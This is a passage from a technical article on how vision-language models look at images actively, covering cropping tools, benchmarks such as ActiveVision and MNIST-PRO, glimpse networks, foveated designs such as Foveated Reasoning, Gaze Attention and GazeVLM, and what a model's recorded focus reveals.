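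These gains show that checking a crop before using it is worthwhile. They are weaker evidence for the Bayesian theory, since a simple vote on whether each crop is legible might work for other reasons. The assumption of perfect reading is also wrong in practice, because the model still made mistakes on the aerial images when people had marked the right region. FOVEA also cannot recover if the model's first proposal is far from the target, because it only adjusts crops near that proposal.

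### How far a crop resembles a saccade

Models that look again at an image while reasoning resemble people moving their eyes. A coarse view guides where to look, each choice can depend on what the last one revealed, and the chosen place gains detail. The models are much slower, though. A person makes several saccades a second, whereas SEAL took 6 seconds to find a target and o3 took 20 seconds to read a notebook.

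Cropping is also optional. People move their eyes every few tenths of a second and get a new detailed view each time, without having to decide that they need one. A model can answer from its first view, and to do better it has to recognise that something is missing. That is hard when shrinking the image has removed the sign so completely that nothing looks missing.

After a saccade, a person keeps only a memory of the last sharp view, whereas a model normally keeps the tokens of every crop alongside those of the original picture. Keeping them should help, but irrelevant crops can make the model's answers worse. *ActiView* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave models either a shrunken picture and the option to enlarge parts of it, or one part of a picture and the option to ask for others. In an example on its homepage, the models kept asking until they had every part, and three out of four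 then answered wrongly. When GPT-4o could also discard views, it dropped one with a distracting price tag and answered correctly.

On ActiView's 325 questions, GPT-4o averaged 66.4% and people scored 84.7%. When given the views that people had selected as containing the clues, GPT-4o scored only 73.5%, so its poor choice of views explains less than half of the gap.

The model also receives a crop as a separate picture, whereas a person who looks at a sign still sees the street around it. The model therefore has to work out where the crop belongs. SEAL stores coordinates for this purpose. PixelEyes gives every region's position in the original photograph, so that the model doesn't have to keep track of several coordinate systems when crops are taken from other crops.

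### Tasks that take many looks

A model can read a small sign from one good crop, but following a tangled rope takes a series of looks, each starting where the last one ended. ActiveVision, published by Zhang, Tao and colleagues in July 2026, has 85 pictures, five for each of 17 tasks that require this kind of repeated looking. Some tasks require counting things scattered over a picture, such as separate areas of grassland. Others require following a path or comparing shapes in different places. A program draws each picture with exact positions and outlines, and an image generator turns the drawing into something like a photograph. The shapes are irregular, so a short verbal description can't capture the details needed to answer.

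Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about 34 seconds per picture. The researchers tested the models at their highest reasoning effort, without tools, and then tested three of them as coding agents that could write and run their own programs:

| July 2026 | Without tools | As a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.2% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9% | not tested |
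| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.7% | not tested |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |

With 85 pictures, GPT-5.5's 10.6% is nine correct answers and Claude Fable 5's 3.5% is three. The order of the models in the first column is therefore weak evidence of which is better, but the gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance. All these figures predate GPT-6 Astra and other recent models, whose scores could be quite different.

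More reasoning hardly helped. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 got nine answers right, up from two at its lowest, but cost nearly a hundred times as much per picture. It also got two right without seeing the pictures. The models undercounted by more as the true number grew. In comparisons, they usually reported no difference, and GPT-5.5 missed every real difference at medium effort and above.

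The coding agents did best at comparing shapes, where a program can cut out a template and measure the match. They took 12 to 15 minutes per picture, and none solved a single picture of tangled loops. One agent had to count the enclosed areas in a network of beads and strands. For a connected network with $V$ beads and $E$ strands, the number is

$$F = E - V + 1$$

The correct count was 77 strands − 68 beads + 1 = 10. The agent used the right formula, but its program confused the strands with cracks between cobblestones, found 67 strands and 56 beads, and returned 12. In a maze, another agent's program mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor. The agent accepted the resulting path, though looking at its own marked-up picture would have exposed the mistake.

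### Putting glimpses together

*MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler picture to find out what goes wrong between one look and the next. Models were shown a 224 × 224 pixel image of a handwritten digit through a 64 × 64 pixel window that moved 32 pixels at a time. The rest of the image was grey. Covering the whole image takes (224 − 64)/32 + 1 = 6 window positions in each direction, or 36 in all. A harder version had two digits side by side.

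In one condition, the model saw only the current glimpse and had to rely on its own notes for the earlier ones. The researchers later stitched the same glimpses into one picture, each in its proper place, and asked the model again. These are the results for one digit and for two, from September 2026:

| Model | Whole picture | Glimpses and notes | Same glimpses, stitched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95% / 89% | 38% / 18% | 81% / 69% |
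| Claude Opus 5 | 93% / 91% | 41% / 13% | 76% / 67% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98% / 97% | 54% / 6% | 81% / 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% / 82% | 29% / 0% | 55% / 6% |

Stitching the glimpses together adds no new part of the digit, so Claude Fable 5 had usually seen enough to recognise it but had failed to combine the pieces. Poor notes are only part of the reason, because the model still scored just 47% and 15% when it could look back at every earlier glimpse. Separate glimpses, even when they remain available, are evidently much less useful to these models than a single image with every piece in its correct position.

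GPT-5.6 Sol had a different problem with two digits. It stopped after about 23 of the 78 allowed steps, having uncovered less than half of the strokes, and stitching could not fill in the rest. Across 1,600 two-digit trials, models answered with a single digit 323 times, and in 238 of those they had uncovered none of the other digit. Once models had put a wrong digit in their notes, they often failed to correct it after later glimpses.

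When given tools, Gemini 3.7 Flash often wrote a program to stitch the glimpses together without being told to, and reached 88% and 63%. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same model family as Sol, worked out a similar method and saved it in a memory that persisted between trials, but used it in only about 2% of trials.

### Too few looks or poor ones

Zhang, Tao and colleagues conclude that current models lack robust active observation. ActiveVision shows that models fail at tasks people do by looking repeatedly, but the failures could have other causes. The encoder may record irregular shapes badly, or the language model may fail to use what the encoder recorded, as in the AllSpark Team's test with rows of small shapes.

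The models' mistakes in following paths suggest poor perception. Three of the tasks require an ordered list of what a route passes or crosses, with at least six steps. Without tools, no model got a whole list right in these three tasks, and most went wrong within the first two steps. A model that read each step correctly 90% of the time would get 53% (0.9⁶) of the six-step lists right, and its mistakes would be spread along the route. If a model saw each crossing clearly but had trouble returning to the picture, it should at least have got the first steps right.

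The coding agents are further evidence that extra looks are not enough. They ran code and made between 18 and 26 image-related tool calls per picture, but still missed errors visible in their own results. MNIST-PRO complicates this explanation, because its digits are large and clear and the models recognise them easily when they see them whole. There, some models stopped looking too soon, and others looked enough but couldn't combine what they saw.

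A version of the rope task could separate these causes. Researchers could cut out a single crossing, enlarge it and ask which way the marked rope continues. A model that fails on one crossing has a problem with perception, which more looks at the same quality won't fix. If it reads every crossing correctly but still can't follow the whole rope, the problem is in choosing where to look or connecting what it sees. Showing people the whole picture too briefly for them to move their eyes would test whether the task requires more than one fixation.

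## Giving a model a fovea

A cropping tool changes which picture a model receives, but the model still processes each crop at a uniform resolution. Some researchers have tried to make the model's vision uneven, either by altering the picture before it reaches the encoder or by limiting which visual tokens the model can use at each step of its answer. They usually want to save computation, and often argue that evolution solved the same problem with the fovea.

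### Glimpse networks

The idea is older than VLMs. Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, built a network that recognised handwritten digits through a series of glimpses. For each glimpse, a sensor cut out three squares centred on the same point, 12, 24 and 48 pixels wide, and shrank the larger two to 12 by 12, so the glimpse was sharp in the middle and became coarser in two steps further out. Each glimpse held 3 × 144 = 432 numbers, whereas the whole picture had 60 × 60 = 3,600 pixels. A recurrent network kept a running summary of the glimpses and used it to select the centre of the next one. After the last glimpse, it classified the digit.

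Choosing a location is a form of hard attention, so the usual training method could not improve it directly. Mnih and colleagues instead let the network pick locations partly at random and rewarded it with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Over $M$ trial runs, the training signal for the locations is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(l_t^i \mid s_t^i)\,(R^i - b_t^i)$$

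where $\pi$ is the probability of choosing location $l_t$ after seeing $s_t$, $R$ is the reward and $b_t$ is the reward the network expected. If it expected to be right 70% of the time, a correct answer gives $R - b = 0.3$ and makes every location chosen in that run slightly more likely. A wrong answer gives −0.7 and makes them less likely. A useless glimpse gets the same credit as the one that revealed the digit, so learning takes many runs.

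A version with four squares and eight glimpses misclassified 10.8% of digits in pictures 100 pixels wide, cluttered with scraps of other digits. A convolutional network of about the same size that saw the whole picture misclassified 16.5%. That network had only one convolutional layer, so the comparison is weak evidence about modern networks. A more lasting advantage is that the computation per glimpse did not grow with the size of the picture.

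*Foveation*, a review of the field by Pramod and Deza (2026), describes such models as having a fovea but no periphery. That fits the simplest version, which processed a single 8-pixel square at a time, but the nested squares provided a crude periphery.

### A fovea that emerges from training

Mnih and colleagues designed the sharp centre by hand. *Emergence of foveal image sampling from learning to attend in visual scenes* (Cheung, Weiss and Olshausen, 2016) tested whether training would produce one. The network had 144 sampling points, which started as an even 12 by 12 grid. Each point took a weighted average of the pixels around it, and training could change the point's position in the grid and the width of the area it averaged. The network had four glimpses to name a digit in a cluttered picture. Because the averages changed smoothly as the grid moved, the network could learn where to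 look without trial-and-error rewards.

When the network could only shift its grid, the points gathered into a dense centre of narrow areas, with wider and more scattered ones around it, much as in a primate's retina. When it could also zoom, the grid stayed far more even. These are the error rates:

| Network | Digits of one size | Digits of varying size |
|---|---|---|
| Even grid, can shift | 11.8% | 31.9% |
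| Learned grid, can shift | 5.1% | 24.4% |
| Learned grid, can shift and zoom | 4.0% | 24.1% |

A fovea therefore seems to do much the same job as a zoom lens, at least for finding and naming digits among clutter.

Few later systems imitated the retina closely. Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) compared 23 earlier designs in *FoAViS* and found a biologically motivated fovea in three and a partial one in nine. The other eleven used plain rectangular crops or applied uneven resolution only after a network had processed the whole image. The paper's own system samples the image along rings spaced further apart with distance from the fixation point and adds the samples to a map-like memory.

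Hassler and colleagues trained the recognition network and the choice of fixations together. This worked better than training the network on random fixations, even when they later gave that network well-chosen ones. A network apparently has to adapt to the kind of fixations it will receive, so a VLM may be at a disadvantage if its fovea is added after training.

### Uneven pictures for existing models

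Adding a fovea to an already trained model is still the test that takes the least compute, because it needs no retraining. Gizdov, Ullman and Harari (2025), in *Seeing More with Less*, gave models such as LLaVA and BLIP-2 pictures sampled densely around one point and sparsely elsewhere, and compared the results with those from evenly sampled pictures that used the same number of pixels. The uneven pictures raised performance by up to 2.7% on GQA and up to 2.0% on VQAv2, two sets of questions about photographs.

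The models also reached up to 80% of their full capability with 3% of the pixels. For a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, 3% is 9,216 pixels, about as many as in a 111 by 83 thumbnail. If a thumbnail is enough for most of the score, the questions can't depend much on fine detail, and a fovea can't improve the score much.

The advantage also depends on the model. In *LLMind*, Debnath, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed fovea with Qwen2.5-VL on VQAv2. It did slightly worse than sampling the image evenly, scoring 52.0% against 52.7% with 3% of the pixels and 58.3% against 59.9% with 5%. They attribute the fixed fovea's weakness to its single fixation, which doesn't depend on what is in the picture.

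Debnath and colleagues' own method moves the sharp area. A small network chooses a smooth warp that enlarges one part of the picture and squeezes the rest. The program shrinks the warped picture evenly, enlarges it again and reverses the warp, which leaves the chosen part sharper than its surroundings. They report that this retains up to 92% of full-resolution performance with 3% of the pixels. But the program adjusts the warp partly by comparing the VLM's answers with the correct ones, which aren't available in ordinary use, so the gains are a poor guide to how well the method would work there.

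The method also restores the picture to its original size before the VLM receives it, so the number of visual tokens stays the same. The method could still reduce data transmission if a camera sent only the sampled pixels. Gizdov and colleagues likewise suggest using their approach in drones and wearable devices.

### Fetching detail during an answer

To save computation inside the VLM, a design has to reduce the number of tokens. Suppose a picture is 2,048 pixels square and each visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels. The whole picture then takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens. Shrinking it to 512 pixels square leaves 256 tokens, and a region of 512 by 512 pixels cut from the original at full detail adds another 256. If every visual token attends to every other, the costs are:

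| Input | Visual tokens | Attention scores per head in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture at full detail | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Coarse view and one fine region | 512 | 0.26 million |
| Coarse view and all 16 fine regions | 4,352 | 18.9 million |

With one fine region, the model processes an eighth as many tokens as it would for the full picture and computes a sixty-fourth as many attention scores. Much of the network's other work grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so the overall saving would fall between the two. The saving also depends on the coarse view showing where to look. If the model tried the regions in random order, it would need 8.5 looks on average, or 2,432 tokens, which is more than half as many as the full picture uses.

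*Foveated Reasoning* (Min, Valkov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a VLM that works this way. It starts with a picture shrunk to 336 by 336 pixels. While generating its answer, it can produce a special token to request more detail. A small added network then uses the model's internal state to choose the position and size of a box. Software cuts that box from the original picture, encodes it and inserts the new tokens into the unfinished answer. Unlike most models with cropping tools, it doesn't have to write out coordinates or start a new run.

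The model first learned from examples that paired another VLM's reasoning with boxes around the things it mentioned. Min and colleagues then rewarded correct answers and penalised large boxes, but only when the answer was right. Without a penalty, the model could simply request most of the picture every time. These are the results on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, for the version with 7 billion parameters:

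| Version | Extra visual tokens | Share of page seen in detail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, coarse view only | 0 | 0% | 55.1% |
| After learning from examples | 36 | 3% | 64.2% |
| After rewards, strong penalty | 63 | 5% | 61.5% |
| After rewards, weak penalty | 355 | 25% | 83.3% |
| After rewards, no penalty | 378 | 28% | 74.8% |
| Ordinary model, full detail | – | 100% | 90.4% |

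With the weak penalty, the model recovered most of the accuracy lost by shrinking the page, using about two looks per question. It still scored seven points below the ordinary model with the full page. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training, which the ordinary model did not have. On Visual7W, a set of questions about everyday photographs, the foveated model scored 61.3% and the ordinary model at full detail scored 48.2%, a gap that seeing less of the picture is very unlikely to fully explain.

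In a timing test on Visual7W with smaller models, the foveated model took 1.06 seconds per question and the ordinary model took 2.23 seconds at full detail. But the ordinary model also produced about 73 tokens of text, while the foveated model wrote no reasoning. When the foveated model did write out its reasoning, it took 2.62 seconds, so generating text can easily use up the time that a fovea saves.

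### Uneven attention to an even picture

Another approach encodes the whole picture at full detail and restricts attention afterwards. *Gaze Attention* (Song, Heo and colleagues, 2026) divides the visual tokens into regions, usually six tokens by six, and averages the keys in each region into one vector. For each new word, every attention head compares its query with these vectors and selects the few regions that match best. It then applies ordinary soft attention to the tokens in those regions, to the text, and to four "context tokens" that summarise the whole picture. A region that a head does not select for one word remains available for the next.

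The model learns all this by predicting text, without rewards or human gaze data. Selecting regions is not differentiable, but the selected regions still receive a training signal through the attention weights. The selection is unreliable early in training, so Song and colleagues begin with many regions and gradually reduce the number.

In their example, a video of eight frames with 576 tokens each has 4,608 tokens in all. Using twenty regions of 36 tokens each, plus four context tokens per frame, reduces that to 752, about 16% of the total. On a set of image tests, using fewer tokens didn't reduce accuracy. A model averaged 60.4 when it used 76 of 576 visual tokens at a time, compared with 59.7 when it used them all.

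The method cut the computation needed for attention by about 84% in one measurement, but in a matched timing test it took 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as ordinary attention because the program first had to select and gather the tokens. Song and colleagues ran that test without the specialised software that normally speeds up attention, and they regard the delay as an engineering problem. For now, the method mostly saves computation and memory, and the encoder still has to process the whole picture.

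GazeVLM uses uneven attention only as a training aid. Ebouky, Carrino and colleagues (2026), in *GazeVLM*, taught a VLM to interrupt its reasoning with a "look", in which it names a target, gives the coordinates of a box and describes what is there. During training, they lowered the attention score of each visual token outside the box by

$$\frac{\alpha D^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $D$ is the token's distance from the box, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the effect grows and $\alpha$ is 4. At a distance of $\sigma$, this multiplies a token's weight relative to those in the box by $e^{-2}$, or 0.14. At twice that distance, the factor is 0.0003. The restriction ends with the look, and the model can use the whole picture again.

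The model first imitated 11,080 examples from a larger VLM and then learned from rewards for correct answers and valid boxes. Afterwards, the team removed the restriction. On HRBench-4k, a test with very large pictures, the model scored 83.4%, against 79.5% for the model it was based on. A control model trained with the same examples and rewards but no restriction scored 79.0%, which is good evidence that training with restricted attention helped.

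GazeVLM doesn't reduce the number of visual tokens, and it generates about twice as much text as the original model, though far less than DeepEyes, which crops repeatedly. It also can't recover anything the encoder missed, and Ebouky and colleagues suggest combining it with cropping for targets only a few pixels wide.

### The argument from evolution

The argument for copying the eye starts with the limited number of distinct image samples the human retina sends to the brain, which Cheung and colleagues estimate at about 300,000. At the finest useful spacing, 120 per degree, these would cover an area only about 5 degrees across. Covering a field 150 degrees across at that spacing would take (150 × 120)² = 324 million samples, over a thousand times as many. Spreading the 300,000 evenly over that field would make even the largest letters on an eye chart illegible.

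Pramod and Deza caution that there is almost no direct evidence that the fovea evolved *to* save resources. The indirect evidence comes from anatomy, differences between species, and computer models in which a fovea reduces computation. The fovea may also have other benefits, and they discuss whether it makes recognition more robust and how it supports action.

A VLM shares the basic constraint, because each extra token requires more computation. But human vision is limited by how much wiring fits in the optic nerve and how much cortex fits in the skull, whereas a company can add processors when a question justifies the expense. The eye also never collects fine detail from the periphery, while a camera has normally recorded every part of a photograph equally well before the VLM receives it, so blurring the photograph discards detail that was already captured.

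The ability to zoom matters more. The eye can turn but not zoom, and in the experiment by Cheung and colleagues, a fovea emerged in networks with the same restriction. Networks that could zoom did at least as well without a pronounced fovea, and a program with an image file can zoom by cropping a region of any size. Pramod and Deza point out that Foveated Reasoning differs from biological foveation because it inspects separate, evenly sharp regions instead of moving a fovea across a continuous scene. Inspecting separate regions is probably the better design for a program working on a stored picture. A robot has more reason to imitate the eye, since it can turn its camera and the scene may change while it looks.

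A system can also look where people look without having a retina. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (2025) describes AdaptiveNN, which takes a quick, coarse view and then a series of crops. It learned only to recognise objects, but it tended to look at faces and hands. The shape of the periphery can still matter, as it did for the agent that Murlidaran and colleagues trained to describe scenes.

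None of these VLM designs reproduces crowding. They lower the resolution of the surroundings or ignore parts of them, whereas crowding preserves texture but loses the arrangement of shapes. Pramod and Deza note that early programs that imitated crowding took six hours to a day per picture, though neural networks have cut this to seconds. In work they review, Anne Harrington and colleagues trained networks on such pictures. The training helped the networks detect objects but not classify them, and it made them more resistant to geometric distortions than to noise. A picture with simulated crowding has as many pixels as the original, so any such benefit would be separate from the saving in computation.

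### What a recorded focus explains

A model that chooses where to look leaves a record of its choices, which seems easier to interpret than thousands of attention weights. How much the record explains depends on what other information the model could use.

In Foveated Reasoning, the model sees fine detail only inside the boxes. If a serial number is illegible in the coarse view and the model reports it correctly, it must have guessed or read it inside a box. The encoder also processes each box separately, so the new tokens can't contain information from elsewhere in the picture. Ordinary visual tokens can contain such information, which complicates tests on them. To test whether the model used a box, researchers could replace the number inside it, leave the coarse view unchanged, and see whether the answer changes.

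However, the record doesn't show that the model needed the box. The coarse view alone was enough to score 55.1% on the documents and 77.2% on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. On documents, the boxes from a smaller version that started from pictures 224 pixels wide covered on average only about a tenth of the area that human annotators had marked as relevant, yet the model scored 61.1%. The annotators may have marked too much, but many correct answers probably depended little on the boxes. Glimpse networks could have the same problem. *Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models* (2015) describes a network whose two-layer structure keeps it from learning to ignore its glimpses and answer directly from its low-resolution input.

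With Gaze Attention, each head has its own record of the regions it selected. If 32 heads each chose two of 16 regions at random, at least one head would use any given region 98.6% of the time. Real heads choose less randomly, but the regions used by a whole layer can still cover much of the picture, and the context tokens summarise all of it. Song and colleagues found that the selected regions overlapped the things the model was describing for 51% to 58% of the words, depending on the layer, compared with 11% for random regions. This is evidence that the selection follows what the model is describing, though one region may be large enough to overlap several objects.

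GazeVLM's record is the easiest to read but constrains the model least, because every visual token remains available during a look. Ebouky and colleagues compared the tokens in each box the model named with an equal number of the most attended tokens. The overlap (tokens in both sets divided by tokens in either) averaged 0.36, so roughly half of the most attended tokens lay outside the box. In the original model, given the same text, about three-quarters lay outside it.

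Preventing the model from looking reduced its accuracy from 82% to 76% on one set of 100 questions and from 76% to 71% on another. The looks seem to help, but most answers stayed correct without them. The test also removed the descriptions that the model writes during each look, so the loss could come from missing text as well as from less focused attention. Ebouky and colleagues recommend using the looks to help check the model's reasoning, but not relying on them as certified evidence when the stakes are high.
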